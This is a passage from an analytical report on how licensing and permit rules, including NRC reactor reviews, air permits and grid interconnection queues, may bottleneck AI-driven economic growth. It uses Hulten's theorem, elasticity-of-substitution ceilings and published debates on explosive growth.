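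| Dow and X-energy, Long Mott, Texas | 320 megawatts | 9 November 2026 | 18 months |

The Clinch River details come from TechSpot's *The US just cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), and the Long Mott details come from Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). The review times start when the NRC accepts an application, so they exclude the months or years a developer spends preparing it.

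The owners can apply for their operating licences during construction, and this second review adds no time overall if the NRC decides before a plant is finished.

The NRC's new licensing route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. All three developers applied before then, so the recent permits show how fast the agency can work under its older rules. NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by up to half, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Clinch River review took only 14 months under the older rules, so the new route may save more in engineering and legal work than in waiting time.

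The agency has also changed its procedure for hearings in which opponents contest an application. These hearings often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year. A hearing will start soon after the NRC accepts a contested issue, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. The standards for getting a licence stay the same.

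A developer can test a reactor without an NRC licence if the Department of Energy authorises it. The department began a pilot programme for such reactors in 2025 and chose 11 projects that August. The Department of War can authorise military reactors in a similar way. Neither authorisation replaces a commercial licence, but a rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants use the results in a commercial application. They must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A company could therefore build a test reactor first and face a shorter NRC review for the commercial version.

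Further changes were still only proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July, and Newsroom America lists a broad proposal on licensing and oversight from September.

Faster reviews don't change the share of energy supply that needs a licence, because every commercial reactor still needs one. They also shorten only part of the wait for a new plant. The owners of the two newest Vogtle reactors applied for their licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. An instant licence would have shortened the time from application to service by only about a quarter.

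### What other power plants need

Manufacturers of the gas turbines used in power plants can generally sell a new design without a regulator's approval. The plant's owner needs an air permit before construction, and a state or local agency reviews the expected emissions and the equipment that will limit them before issuing it. Some states also require a siting certificate, as Ohio does for most plants of 50 megawatts or more.

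Solar panels and large batteries also need no government design approval. Electrical and fire codes usually require third-party certification, in which a testing laboratory lists the equipment. Wind-turbine makers commonly get their designs certified by private bodies because lenders and insurers ask for it. Public authorities mostly decide where turbines can go, considering the distance from houses, the access roads and the effects on wildlife. The FAA also checks whether tall turbines would endanger aircraft.

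The approval process for offshore wind farms is closer to facility licensing, because the Interior Department approves each construction plan and an independent engineer checks the design and installation. Two projects, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, account for 1.5 GW of the 86 GW of generating capacity planned for 2026.

Permits also let the government block a technology it dislikes. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), an analysis for the Environmental Defense Fund, reports that the Trump administration blocked permits for solar and wind power on federal land and halted offshore wind projects. Courts reversed some of these actions. The hardware had not become less safe, so faster technical reviews would not have helped the developers.

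Developers in rural Texas face few such decisions. The state does not require a siting permit for solar farms or batteries, and its counties have little power over land use. A solar farm on private land outside a city may need only a stormwater notice and minor local approvals, unless it affects a wetland or another protected site. This matters for the national figure because the EIA expects Texas to add 40 percent of the country's new solar capacity and 53 percent of its new battery capacity in 2026. Together these come to about 30 GW, or 35 percent of all capacity planned for the year.

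The European Union has tried to limit the wait for permits. A 2023 directive requires member states to decide on most onshore renewable projects within 12 months in areas set aside for such projects, and within two years elsewhere.

Hydropower is a borderline case for the narrow count. A private company or city generally needs a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to build and run a hydroelectric dam. The licence lasts for decades and covers both the dam's safety and the river's flow. But federal agencies own about half of US hydropower capacity, and their dams don't need this licence.

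### Power lines and pipelines

A new power plant may also depend on transmission lines or pipelines that need their own permits. State utility commissions generally decide whether a transmission line is necessary and where it may run. A line through three states can need approval from each, plus federal approval wherever it crosses federal land. No authority has to approve the design of the cables or pylons before they can be sold.

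The SunZia power line from New Mexico to Arizona is an extreme example of slow approval. Its developers applied to cross federal land in 2008 and received final approval for the route in 2023, after an earlier approval and a change of route. Construction began within months. The 3.65 GW wind farm that depends on the line had no approval problem of its own, but the wait for the route delayed its planned opening to 2026.

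Approval of interstate gas pipelines is more centralised. FERC decides whether the public needs a pipeline and approves its route. FERC's certificate then lets the company take land along that route in return for compensation. States can still hold up a project by refusing water-quality certification under the Clean Water Act.

The National Petroleum Council (2025), which advises the Energy Secretary and draws most of its members from the oil and gas industry, blames permitting for a shortage of pipelines. It notes that demand for gas rose by 49 percent between 2013 and 2024, while pipeline capacity rose by only 26 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because some older pipelines had room to spare and much of the new demand came from export terminals on the Gulf Coast, fairly near large gas fields. Still, a gas plant that has its own permit cannot run unless a pipeline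 can supply it with fuel.

### Grid connection

Almost every large plant that sells electricity also needs permission to connect to the grid. A utility or non-profit grid operator, not a public authority, usually grants this permission through a contract.

Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that grid operators require a series of studies before a plant can be built. The developer applies and joins a queue. Engineers then calculate whether the plant would overload lines or equipment, which upgrades would prevent this, and how much of the cost the developer must pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The plant may then have to wait for the upgrades.

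A plant may not connect to the grid without a contract with the grid operator, so the contract works much like an approval. The operator generally can't reject a plant just because it would prefer a different one, but it can charge so much for upgrades that the project becomes unprofitable.

Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures, reported by the American Public Power Association, show that 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting in interconnection queues at the end of 2025, about one and a half times the capacity of all existing American power plants. In the same figures, the median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that plants opening in the first half of 2026 had entered the queue a median of 4.8 years earlier, a period that includes construction as well as the wait for permission.

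The queue is much larger than the capacity the studies are holding back. Of the capacity that entered it between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. Many developers apply in several places to find out where connection is cheap, which adds to the engineers' work. More than 40 percent withdraw even after signing an agreement, so other obstacles must matter too.

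The interconnection queue has been shrinking. S&P Global (2026) put it at 1,740 GW in June 2026, with renewables and batteries making up 83 percent. Berkeley Lab's data, which differ somewhat in coverage, also show a decline. The decline followed a 2023 FERC reform, and most operators now study projects in groups and charge developers more for dropping out. Gas capacity in the queue, however, rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi.

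Texas connects plants faster partly because its grid operator requires fewer upgrades before they connect. If a line is overloaded, the operator orders plants to reduce their output. Developers therefore connect earlier but risk selling less electricity.

### Narrow and wide counts

The narrow count for energy covers nuclear power and, optionally, hydropower. The wide count adds every other plant that needed at least one project permit. The wide count leaves out grid connection because an interconnection agreement is a contract and most of the companies that sign them are not authorities.

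| Measure | Narrow count: nuclear only | Narrow count with hydropower | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used, 2025 | 9% | 9% | over 95% |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 18% | 24% | over 90% |
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 8% | 15% | over 90% |
| Capacity added, 2025 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 65–100% |
| Capacity planned for 2026 | 0% | under 0.1% | 65–100% |
| Capacity under development, without storage | 3% | 7% | 80–100% |

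The narrow figures follow from official and industry data, but the wide ones are rough estimates. The wide figures are high for existing supply because nearly all power plants, refineries, mines and oil wells need some kind of permit. Many old coal plants predate modern air-pollution laws but have since needed operating permits.

The lower figure for new capacity, 65 percent, applies if none of the solar farms and batteries planned in Texas for 2026 needs a real project permit, and the upper figure applies if all of them do. The 2025 estimate uses the same proportion. For capacity under development, the lower figure excludes all plants in the Texas grid region, which is too strict because gas plants there need air permits. Counting grid connection as an approval would bring all three ranges close to 100 percent.

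For nuclear power, the exposed share is quite different from the covered share because existing reactors can keep generating under their current licences. Their owners must still apply for renewals, which usually last 20 years. For new plants, the two shares are nearly the same.

Tillmann counts 77 GW of capacity that had its permits but was not yet under construction, almost two years' worth of additions at the 2025 rate. These projects may have been waiting for a grid connection, equipment, customers or money. Permits were no longer delaying them, unless a line or pipeline they depended on still lacked one.

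### A data centre with its own power plant

A developer who cannot wait for the grid may build a power plant next to the data centre. If a data centre needs 100 megawatts around the clock and sells no electricity, it does not need a place in the queue for new power plants. It does not need a reactor either, so its power supply can have a narrow count of zero.

For gas turbines, the main remaining approval is the air permit, and the choice of equipment affects how hard it is to get. Simple turbines that emit 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides would produce roughly 380 tons a year at this output. In an area that meets federal air standards, a plant of this kind that emits 250 tons of a pollutant a year is a "major source" and needs a more demanding permit. A catalytic system that removes 90% of the nitrogen oxides would cut those emissions to about 38 tons. If the plant also stays below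 the limits for other pollutants, it can usually apply for a simpler state permit.

The Clean Air Act gives agencies a year to decide on a major-source permit once the application is complete. Preparing the application can add months because the developer has to model the effect on local air quality. A simpler permit often takes a few months.

xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024 without an air permit, arguing that they were exempt because they were temporary. Environmental groups disputed this. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about six months after xAI applied. The permit requirement did not delay the data centre, but a company that relies on a disputed exemption risks fines or an order to shut down.

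Solar panels and batteries don't need an air permit, but they need far more land. Panels that average a quarter of their maximum output would need at least 400 megawatts of capacity to supply an average of 100 megawatts, and they would cover about 2,400 acres, or nearly four square miles. Batteries would need to store 1,600 megawatt-hours to cover 16 hours without sun. Cloudy weeks would require still more panels and batteries, or a backup generator, which may need an air permit.

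A 400-megawatt solar farm is feasible, since the largest solar project due to open in 2026, Tehuacana Creek in Texas, has 837 megawatts of panels. The approval time depends mainly on where the farm is built. The paperwork might take weeks in parts of rural Texas, but a county that requires a special land-use permit may take a year or more and can refuse, as with the data centres in Loudoun County.

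| On-site supply | Approval of the design | Main project approvals | Likely time for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines with strong emission controls | None | State or local air permit; sometimes a siting certificate | A few months to a year |
| Gas turbines as a major source | None | Major-source air permit; sometimes a siting certificate | Up to a year, plus preparation |
| Solar panels and batteries | Private listing | Land-use, electrical and fire permits | Weeks to more than a year |
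| Small reactor | NRC | Construction permit and operating licence | 14 to 22 months for the construction permit in recent cases |

The times for gas and solar power are rough estimates for projects without lawsuits. They suggest a company could get a gas or solar plant for its own data centre approved well before a typical new plant gets through the grid queue. The company may still need a study by the local utility if it wants the grid as backup.

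For new gas plants, equipment may take longer to get than permits. Taylor and Reolfi name the limited supply of turbines as an obstacle, and buyers of large models have faced waits of several years. If the nearest pipeline is full, a new one can also take years. Batteries are easier to get in quantity. Operators added 8.3 GW of them in the first half of 2026 and planned another 54 GW by the end of 2028, according to EIA (2026).

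## How a share of the economy translates into slower growth

The requirement for prior approval covers about half a percent of GDP in the narrow count of products and over 90 percent of energy supply in the wide count. Neither figure measures lost growth, which also depends on how well the rest of the economy can do without the part awaiting approval.

### Adding up industries

Dourado expected AI to transform media, which is perhaps 2 percent of world output, but to do little for housing, energy, transport and health care, so total output would hardly change. Even within media, the gain might be small. Dourado had two television channels as a child in Portugal, and guessed that the amount of available content had since grown about a million-fold. Another million-fold increase might change nothing, because the hard part is already choosing what to ignore.

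One reply is that a single industry not held back by approval could grow until it drove overall growth. Semiconductors are the usual candidate, since a new chip needs no approval before sale and AI increases the demand for chips. An industry's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP times its own growth rate. Semiconductors and other electronic components are about 0.4 percent of American GDP, so at 30 percent growth a year they would add only 0.12 percentage points at first. But if everything else grew by 2 percent a year, their share would rise, and after about 12 years they would add 2 percentage points, roughly as much as the whole economy usually grows. At 100 percent growth a year, they would add that much in less than three years.

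This arithmetic works only if the industry's revenue grows as fast as its output, which has not generally been true of computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip had grown 50 million-fold. Prices fell so fast that buyers spent a smaller share of their income on far more computing.

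The AI boom may have reversed this, given how fast investment in computers grew in 2026. The reply therefore works against the idea that a small industry must stay unimportant, but less well against the idea that large blocked industries will hold it back, because chips need factories, data centres and electricity.

### Hulten's theorem

The standard rule for adding up industries comes from Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. For small changes,

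growth in the economy's productivity = Σ *λᵢ* × (productivity gain in industry *i*)

Here *λᵢ* is the industry's Domar weight, its sales divided by GDP. Productivity means output per unit of all inputs, including labour, machines, and purchased parts and materials.

Domar weights usually add up to more than one. In the three-firm economy described earlier, with a GDP of $200 million, the parts maker sold $60 million and the aircraft maker and the bakery sold $100 million each. Their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3. If all three firms become 10 percent more productive, GDP rises by about 13 percent. The increase exceeds 10 percent because the aircraft maker benefits from receiving more parts as well as from its own improvement.

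Suppose instead that only the aircraft maker becomes more productive, by 10 percent. It turns the same parts and labour into $110 million of aircraft, and GDP rises by $10 million, or 5 percent, which is the Domar weight of 0.5 times 10 percent. Using value added gives the same answer, because the firm accounts for 20 percent of GDP and its value added rises by 25 percent, from $40 million to $50 million. The result is wrong only if someone multiplies the firm's share of value added by a productivity gain measured relative to sales.

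The approved products in the narrow count have a value added of about 0.56 percent of American GDP. If their sales are twice their value added, as they are for completed civil aircraft, their Domar weight is about 1.1 percent. If AI could make these industries 10 percent more productive and approval rules blocked the entire gain, the economy would forgo about 0.11 percent of GDP, or some $34 billion a year. If the gain would otherwise have arrived evenly over ten years, annual growth would be about 0.01 percentage points lower. Counting the whole car industry would roughly double these figures.

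Hulten assumed competitive markets, in which the price of a product equals the cost of making one more. That assumption can fail if only a few firms hold approvals, because they can then charge more than that cost. The output they choose not to produce would have been worth more to buyers than the labour and materials it would have required. Like the covered share, the Domar weight leaves out products that approval rules have kept off the market.

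### Why the theorem fails for large changes

Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP. By Hulten's theorem, an equal productivity loss in either would reduce GDP equally. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses this comparison to explain why the theorem is only a first approximation. A power failure would do more damage than the closure of Walmart's shops, because customers could go to other shops if Walmart closed, but those shops would also close without power.

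The theorem becomes inaccurate for large shocks because the spending shares it uses as weights change. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises proportionally more than its quantity falls, so users spend a larger share of their income on it, and each further cut reduces output by more than the last. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another. At an elasticity of one, spending shares stay constant and the theorem holds for shocks of any size. Below one, the goods are complements, so a shortage of one makes the others less useful.

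Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23 percent if oil keeps its initial weight, but by 0.61 percent if the observed rise in its weight is included. The higher estimate in effect uses the average of oil's weights before and after the shocks. That average must have been about 2.7 times the initial weight, so oil's share of world spending rose more than fourfold.

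Complementarity also makes gains smaller than the theorem predicts, so the errors don't cancel out. Over the long run, industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of total spending and pull down average productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this reduced cumulative American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Approval rules are more likely to make an industry fall behind as others improve, and they seldom cause the kind of sudden loss that an oil embargo does. The theorem is accurate enough for a modest lag, but it could badly understate the cost in an economy that AI had made several times larger.

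### A ceiling on output

An extreme case sets a limit on the damage. Let the output of approved goods stay fixed forever while everything else becomes unlimited. Call approved output *X*, all other output *Z* and GDP *Y*, and let them combine with a constant elasticity of substitution *σ*:

*Y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) = *a* × *X*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *b* × *Z*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)

The constants *a* and *b* reflect how much buyers want of each. The exponent is negative when *σ* is below one; at *σ* = 0.5, for example, it is −1, and the equation becomes 1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*. The ceiling follows in four steps.

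1. In competitive markets, the share of spending that goes to approved goods is *s* = *a* × (*X*/*Y*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*).
2. As *Z* grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero because of the negative exponent. Only the approved term remains, so the new GDP, *Y\**, satisfies *Y\**^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) = *a* × *X*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*).
3. Dividing both sides by the original *Y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) gives (*Y\**/*Y*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) = *s*.
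4. Solving for the ratio gives *Y\**/*Y* = *s*^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

Jones and Tonetti derive the same formula but write it in terms of the share that becomes unlimited instead of the share that stays fixed. The table shows the size the economy could reach, as a multiple of its present size.

| Initial share of approved goods | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
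| 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.35 |

The elasticity matters at least as much as the share. Reducing the share from 30 percent to 3 percent raises the ceiling tenfold at *σ* = 0.5, but less than doubles it at *σ* = 0.2. A careful measurement of the share is therefore of limited use without a rough idea of the elasticity.

No estimate appears to exist of the elasticity of substitution between approved goods and everything else. Economists have mostly estimated how easily machines replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite values from 0.3 to 0.7, and another survey of American evidence gives 0.45 to 0.87. These are at best a rough guide to the elasticity for approved goods. Buyers can adapt more over ten years than over one, so a low value suits a sudden shortage better than a gradual one.

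The elasticity has a visible effect long before the supply of anything becomes unlimited. In the next table, approved goods are assumed to start at 10 percent of spending, and their output never grows.

| Elasticity | GDP when the rest doubles | GDP when the rest grows tenfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.90 | 9.1 | none |
| 1 | 1.87 | 7.9 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
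| 0.3 | 1.73 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The simple formula (1 − *s*) × *g*, which reduces the growth rate in proportion to the approved share, corresponds to the top row. It is fine for a change of a few percent, where all the rows give nearly the same answer, but it is the most optimistic case for a tenfold change. At *σ* = 0.2, the economy has almost reached its ceiling by the time the part outside the approved share has grown tenfold.

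### What the ceiling assumes

The formula's most important assumption is that approved output stays fixed. In practice, authorities keep approving new hardware, and manufacturers keep building hardware that is already approved. The ceiling rises in proportion to approved output. With a 10 percent share and an elasticity of 0.5, approved output growing by 3 percent a year would raise the ceiling from 10 times today's GDP to 18 times after 20 years.

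An example in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows how much the freeze matters. In it, AI takes over 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost, and the other 10 percent are not automated. The workers and machines freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which then have ten times as many inputs as before. At *σ* = 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If nothing could move, it would rise only tenfold, as in the first table.

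For approved hardware, the larger figure is closer to the truth when a firm can make more copies of an old design. The smaller figure is closer when every additional unit needs a new permission that nobody grants. Almost no industry is at either extreme. Builders, for example, need a permit for each new house, but local governments issue a great many of these permits every year.

A single elasticity also treats all approved goods as equally hard to replace. An airline that can't get a new model can keep flying the old one, while a data centre without a grid connection or a generator can't operate. And "everything else" in the formula includes labour, land and copper, none of which would be unlimited, so an economy could reach some other limit well before this one.

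### How weak links slow growth in a model

The ceiling is an end point with no dates, and Jones and Tonetti model the path to it. In their economy, production requires every task in a fixed set, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms give a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so output is limited by the scarcest ones, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". Research depends on the same tasks, so automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

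Simple calculations show how much weak links limit growth. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If it became unlimited, GDP would rise by just under 1 percent, or by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Dourado estimates that media has about the same share, so the formula supports the intuition that even unlimited media would do little for growth. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under a fifth.

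They also find that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. A rule that keeps machines out of a new use could therefore slow growth significantly, even if machines kept improving in their existing uses.

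The 87 percent figure is uncertain. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1, and it relies on ChatGPT's judgements about which tasks were automated in which decade, a method that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

They simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across business as a whole, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give somewhat higher figures, with income 15 percent above trend in the slow case and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fast one.

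The model's settings have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft used an elasticity of 0.5 and put income 19 percent above trend in 2060. The March draft used 0.3. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to the paper, was quoting 0.2. Other inputs changed as well, so the elasticity alone doesn't explain the difference between 19 and 13 percent.

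The model doesn't include approval rules. Its weak links are tasks that people still do, and some approvals are such tasks. If the law requires a human official to check every set of drawings, machines can't take over that work however good they become. Jones and Tonetti examine a case in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks. In the slow scenario, this makes almost no difference for 75 years, and growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, only after that. In the fast scenario, the remaining human tasks matter much sooner, because without them income would become infinite before 2060.

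Critics have objected that weak links need not stay weak. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. This objection is persuasive for technical obstacles. If turbines are scarce, a company can profit greatly from building a better turbine factory. The objection is weaker for legal obstacles, because research doesn't entitle a company to build on land where the county has refused permission. Research can still help a company avoid the rule, for example with a design that doesn't need approval.

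Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to replace most human labour around 2030, raising growth to at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy. This forecast is more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti's, but it makes approval more important. If human labour is no longer the scarce input, power plants and factories probably will be, and they need permits.

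### Regulation as an obstacle to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. One was that regulation would prevent it. They judged this "unlikely" but did not rule it out. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

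They were considering rules on training and using AI, such as limits on very large training runs or a ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals. Hardware approval differs from these rules, so each of their reasons needs to be examined separately.

Their main reason is that a government that blocked AI would give up potential gains worth several times its country's present income. It might also fall behind its military rivals. The same reasoning applies to hardware, at least when its connection to AI is obvious. A government that wants more AI has a reason to approve the power plants that AI needs.

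Another reason is that training AI to a given level of performance takes less computing power over time. Research on image recognition found that the amount needed halved every 9 to 16 months, so a rule aimed at large computing clusters would gradually become less effective. No comparable trend would help the builder of a power plant avoid a rule. Nobody can run a gigawatt of generators in secret, and a warehouse will always be big enough for an inspector to find.

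Their historical example is England, which passed laws to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. But the laws restricted exports, and factory owners did not need permission to use the machines at home. The case is therefore rather poor evidence that a domestic permit system will collapse, though it is good evidence that a technology will spread to other countries.

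Erdil and Besiroglu also expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than nuclear energy regulation. They reason that countries want AI, like nuclear weapons, much more than they ever wanted nuclear energy. But nuclear energy is itself a case of hardware that needs approval before use, so their assessment supports only the limited conclusion that governments are unlikely to hold back a very valuable technology everywhere for decades, though some may hold back particular kinds of hardware for a long time.

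They also distinguish between delaying a surge in growth and dampening it, and find no compelling evidence that regulation could have substantially dampened earlier industrial surges.

### When a delay lowers growth

The frozen output in the ceiling formula describes a ban, not an approval that takes five years. To model the delay, suppose that approved goods always embody technology five years old while everything else is up to date, and that without the lag they would account for 10 percent of spending. The loss then depends on how fast technology improves.

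| Yearly improvement | Output lost at *σ* = 0.5 | Output lost at *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 21% | 53% |

When growth is 3 percent a year, five-year-old technology is nearly as good as new, but at 30 percent a year it is only about a quarter as productive, and the losses become very large. However, an economy growing by 30 percent a year makes up a 21 percent shortfall in about 11 months and a 53 percent shortfall in less than three years. Once the lag is constant, the approved goods improve as fast as everything else, and growth is 30 percent with or without the lag. However essential the goods are, the economy can't fall more than five years behind, because at worst all the technology it uses is five years old.

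This result is reassuring only if the lag stays the same. Suppose an agency can decide on 100 designs a year, and applications start at 100 and grow by 30 percent a year. After five years applicants are submitting 371 designs a year, and the backlog is about 676, nearly seven years' work. A new applicant then waits longer in the queue than any of the technical reviews would take, and the wait keeps growing. The agency's capacity now limits how fast new designs reach the market, and the effect is much closer to a freeze. The number of decisions an authority can make in a year may matter more than how long each one takes.

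### When approval is the slowest step

Approval delays a project only if it comes after everything else the project needs. If a power plant's permit takes 12 months and its turbines take 30, an instant permit saves no time, provided the owner can order the turbines before the permit is granted. Approval was also not the slowest step at Clinch River and Long Mott.

In health care, approval is one obstacle among many. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a hospital that wants to use AI to read medical images faces medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' billing codes and state medical boards. Abolishing device approval would leave the last three in place. The article reports that OECD economists expect such friction to keep AI's contribution to annual productivity growth to about half a percentage point, while Goldman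 Sachs projects 1.5 points and regards investment and worker retraining as the main limits.

But AI could make approval the slowest step where it isn't now. Imagine a machine that takes four years to design, 18 months to approve and four years to put into production. Approval takes up 16 percent of those nine and a half years. If AI cuts the design and production times by three-quarters, the total falls to three and a half years, and approval takes up 43 percent of it. The project is still much faster than before, but further improvements in AI would save less and less time unless approval also became faster. Evidence that approvals rarely cause the longest delay today is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which everything else has sped up.

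### Substitutes and copies

The argument also requires that buyers can't avoid the rule by switching to another product. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If the FAA holds up one manufacturer's new airliner, airlines can buy from another. If it held up all new airliners, airlines would have no close substitute, though they could still buy more of the old ones. A slow decision on one product therefore usually causes a smaller loss than the product's sales suggest, but a rule that stops a whole category can cause a larger one.

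In energy, gas turbines or solar panels can often replace a reactor, though they usually need project permits too. Substitution helps least with buildings. Someone who needs a warehouse can occasionally convert an old factory, but the supply of old factories is limited.

Building abroad is another way to avoid slow approval, though it works better for some goods than for others. A country can import servers, and an AI company can train a model wherever there is power, but houses and most electricity have to be close to the people who use them. Foreign construction can also protect world output without doing much for the country with the slow rules.

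Manufacturers don't need a new design approval to build more copies of an approved design, as Boeing's rising deliveries of long-certified airliners show, but they forgo the improvements a new design would bring. If AI could design an airliner that burned 20 percent less fuel, an airline that had to keep buying the old model would miss the fuel savings but could still operate its flights. Hulten's theorem suits this kind of loss fairly well, because the loss is a limited improvement multiplied by a small weight. Copying doesn't help when a product has no approved predecessor, and it helps little when a product needs a project permit.

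### Whether the rules would stay the same

Scarcity would create pressure to change the approval rules. In the case with a 10 percent share and an elasticity of 0.2, if output of the approved goods stayed frozen while output of everything else doubled, spending on the approved goods would rise from 10 percent of GDP to 64 percent. Voters and companies would be unlikely to tolerate that for long if changing the law could end it. The recent reforms of reactor licensing came after far weaker pressure.

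The same high prices would benefit anyone who already held an approval, so owners of existing houses, certified designs and connected power plants would gain from keeping newcomers out. Dourado thought no AI model could replace the political work of overcoming their opposition. AI may well help applicants prepare their documents and officials check them, which would shorten the technical part of a review. But it would not shorten a public comment period that the law fixes at 60 days, or change the vote of a county board that does not want the building.

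## How the share changes when the economy grows fast

Today's shares may be a poor guide to an economy that AI has made several times larger, because industries wouldn't all grow at the same rate. Some forecasters expect prices in regulated industries to rise until those industries account for almost all of GDP. Others expect production to shift towards machinery, metals and buildings, with output doubling about once a year.

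### Rising prices in slow-growing industries

In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) starts with a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors, which shows that education, health care and housing have become far more expensive while goods such as televisions have become cheaper. Andreessen blames regulation, licensing and cartels for keeping technology from lowering prices in the first group. He argues that spending on those sectors therefore grows as a percentage of GDP and, in the limit, reaches 99 percent.

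How soon regulated goods would reach 99 percent of spending depends on how buyers respond to prices. Suppose these goods start at half of all spending, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them and everything else. If their relative price rises by 3 percent a year, they reach 99 percent after about 310 years. If it rises by 30 percent a year, because AI is making everything else cheaper that fast, it takes about 35 years. A 99 percent share is therefore remote at ordinary rates of growth but conceivable if growth is explosive. If the elasticity were one instead of 0.5, the share would stay at half however fast the relative price rose.

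However, prices can rise like this without any regulation. If factory workers become twice as productive, their wages can double without making goods more expensive. A barber still gives the same number of haircuts a day, but barbershops have to pay more to keep their staff, so the price of a haircut doubles relative to factory goods. Economists call this cost disease. It probably explains part of the rise in the cost of teaching and nursing, which also take a lot of labour.

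The 99 percent is not a forecast of the covered share, because Andreessen's chart sorts sectors by their price trends rather than by whether the law requires approval before use. A smartphone needs a radio certificate before sale, yet phones have improved enormously for the money. Universities have raised their fees with no hardware regulator involved. Construction is a harder case because it has both slow productivity growth and permit requirements, and a price trend can't separate their effects.

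### Clancy and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

The economist Matt Clancy made a milder case in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023). They debated whether AI that could do most or all human work would bring at least ten times the past century's growth rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

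Clancy expected a very large number of small obstacles to add up, but did not think any single one would prevent such growth. Some of these obstacles were forms of prior approval, such as planning permission, drug trials and clearance for autonomous aircraft. Others, such as the time crops take to grow and audiences' preference for live performers, did not involve approval.

Clancy accepted that some industries would escape these obstacles and improve explosively. But their products would become cheap, and unless demand for them grew dramatically, they would make up little of GDP. For example, if the price of a machine falls by 90 percent and buyers take three times as many, spending on it falls by 70 percent. The covered share of GDP would then rise even without new rules, because spending on uncovered goods had shrunk.

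Besiroglu replied, much as in the review with Erdil, that AI could raise output by orders of magnitude, which would create powerful incentives to remove or bypass any rule that limited this growth. Besiroglu also suggested, with regret, that the people who profited from AI might come to shape the rules, because workers whose labour had lost its value would have less political influence.

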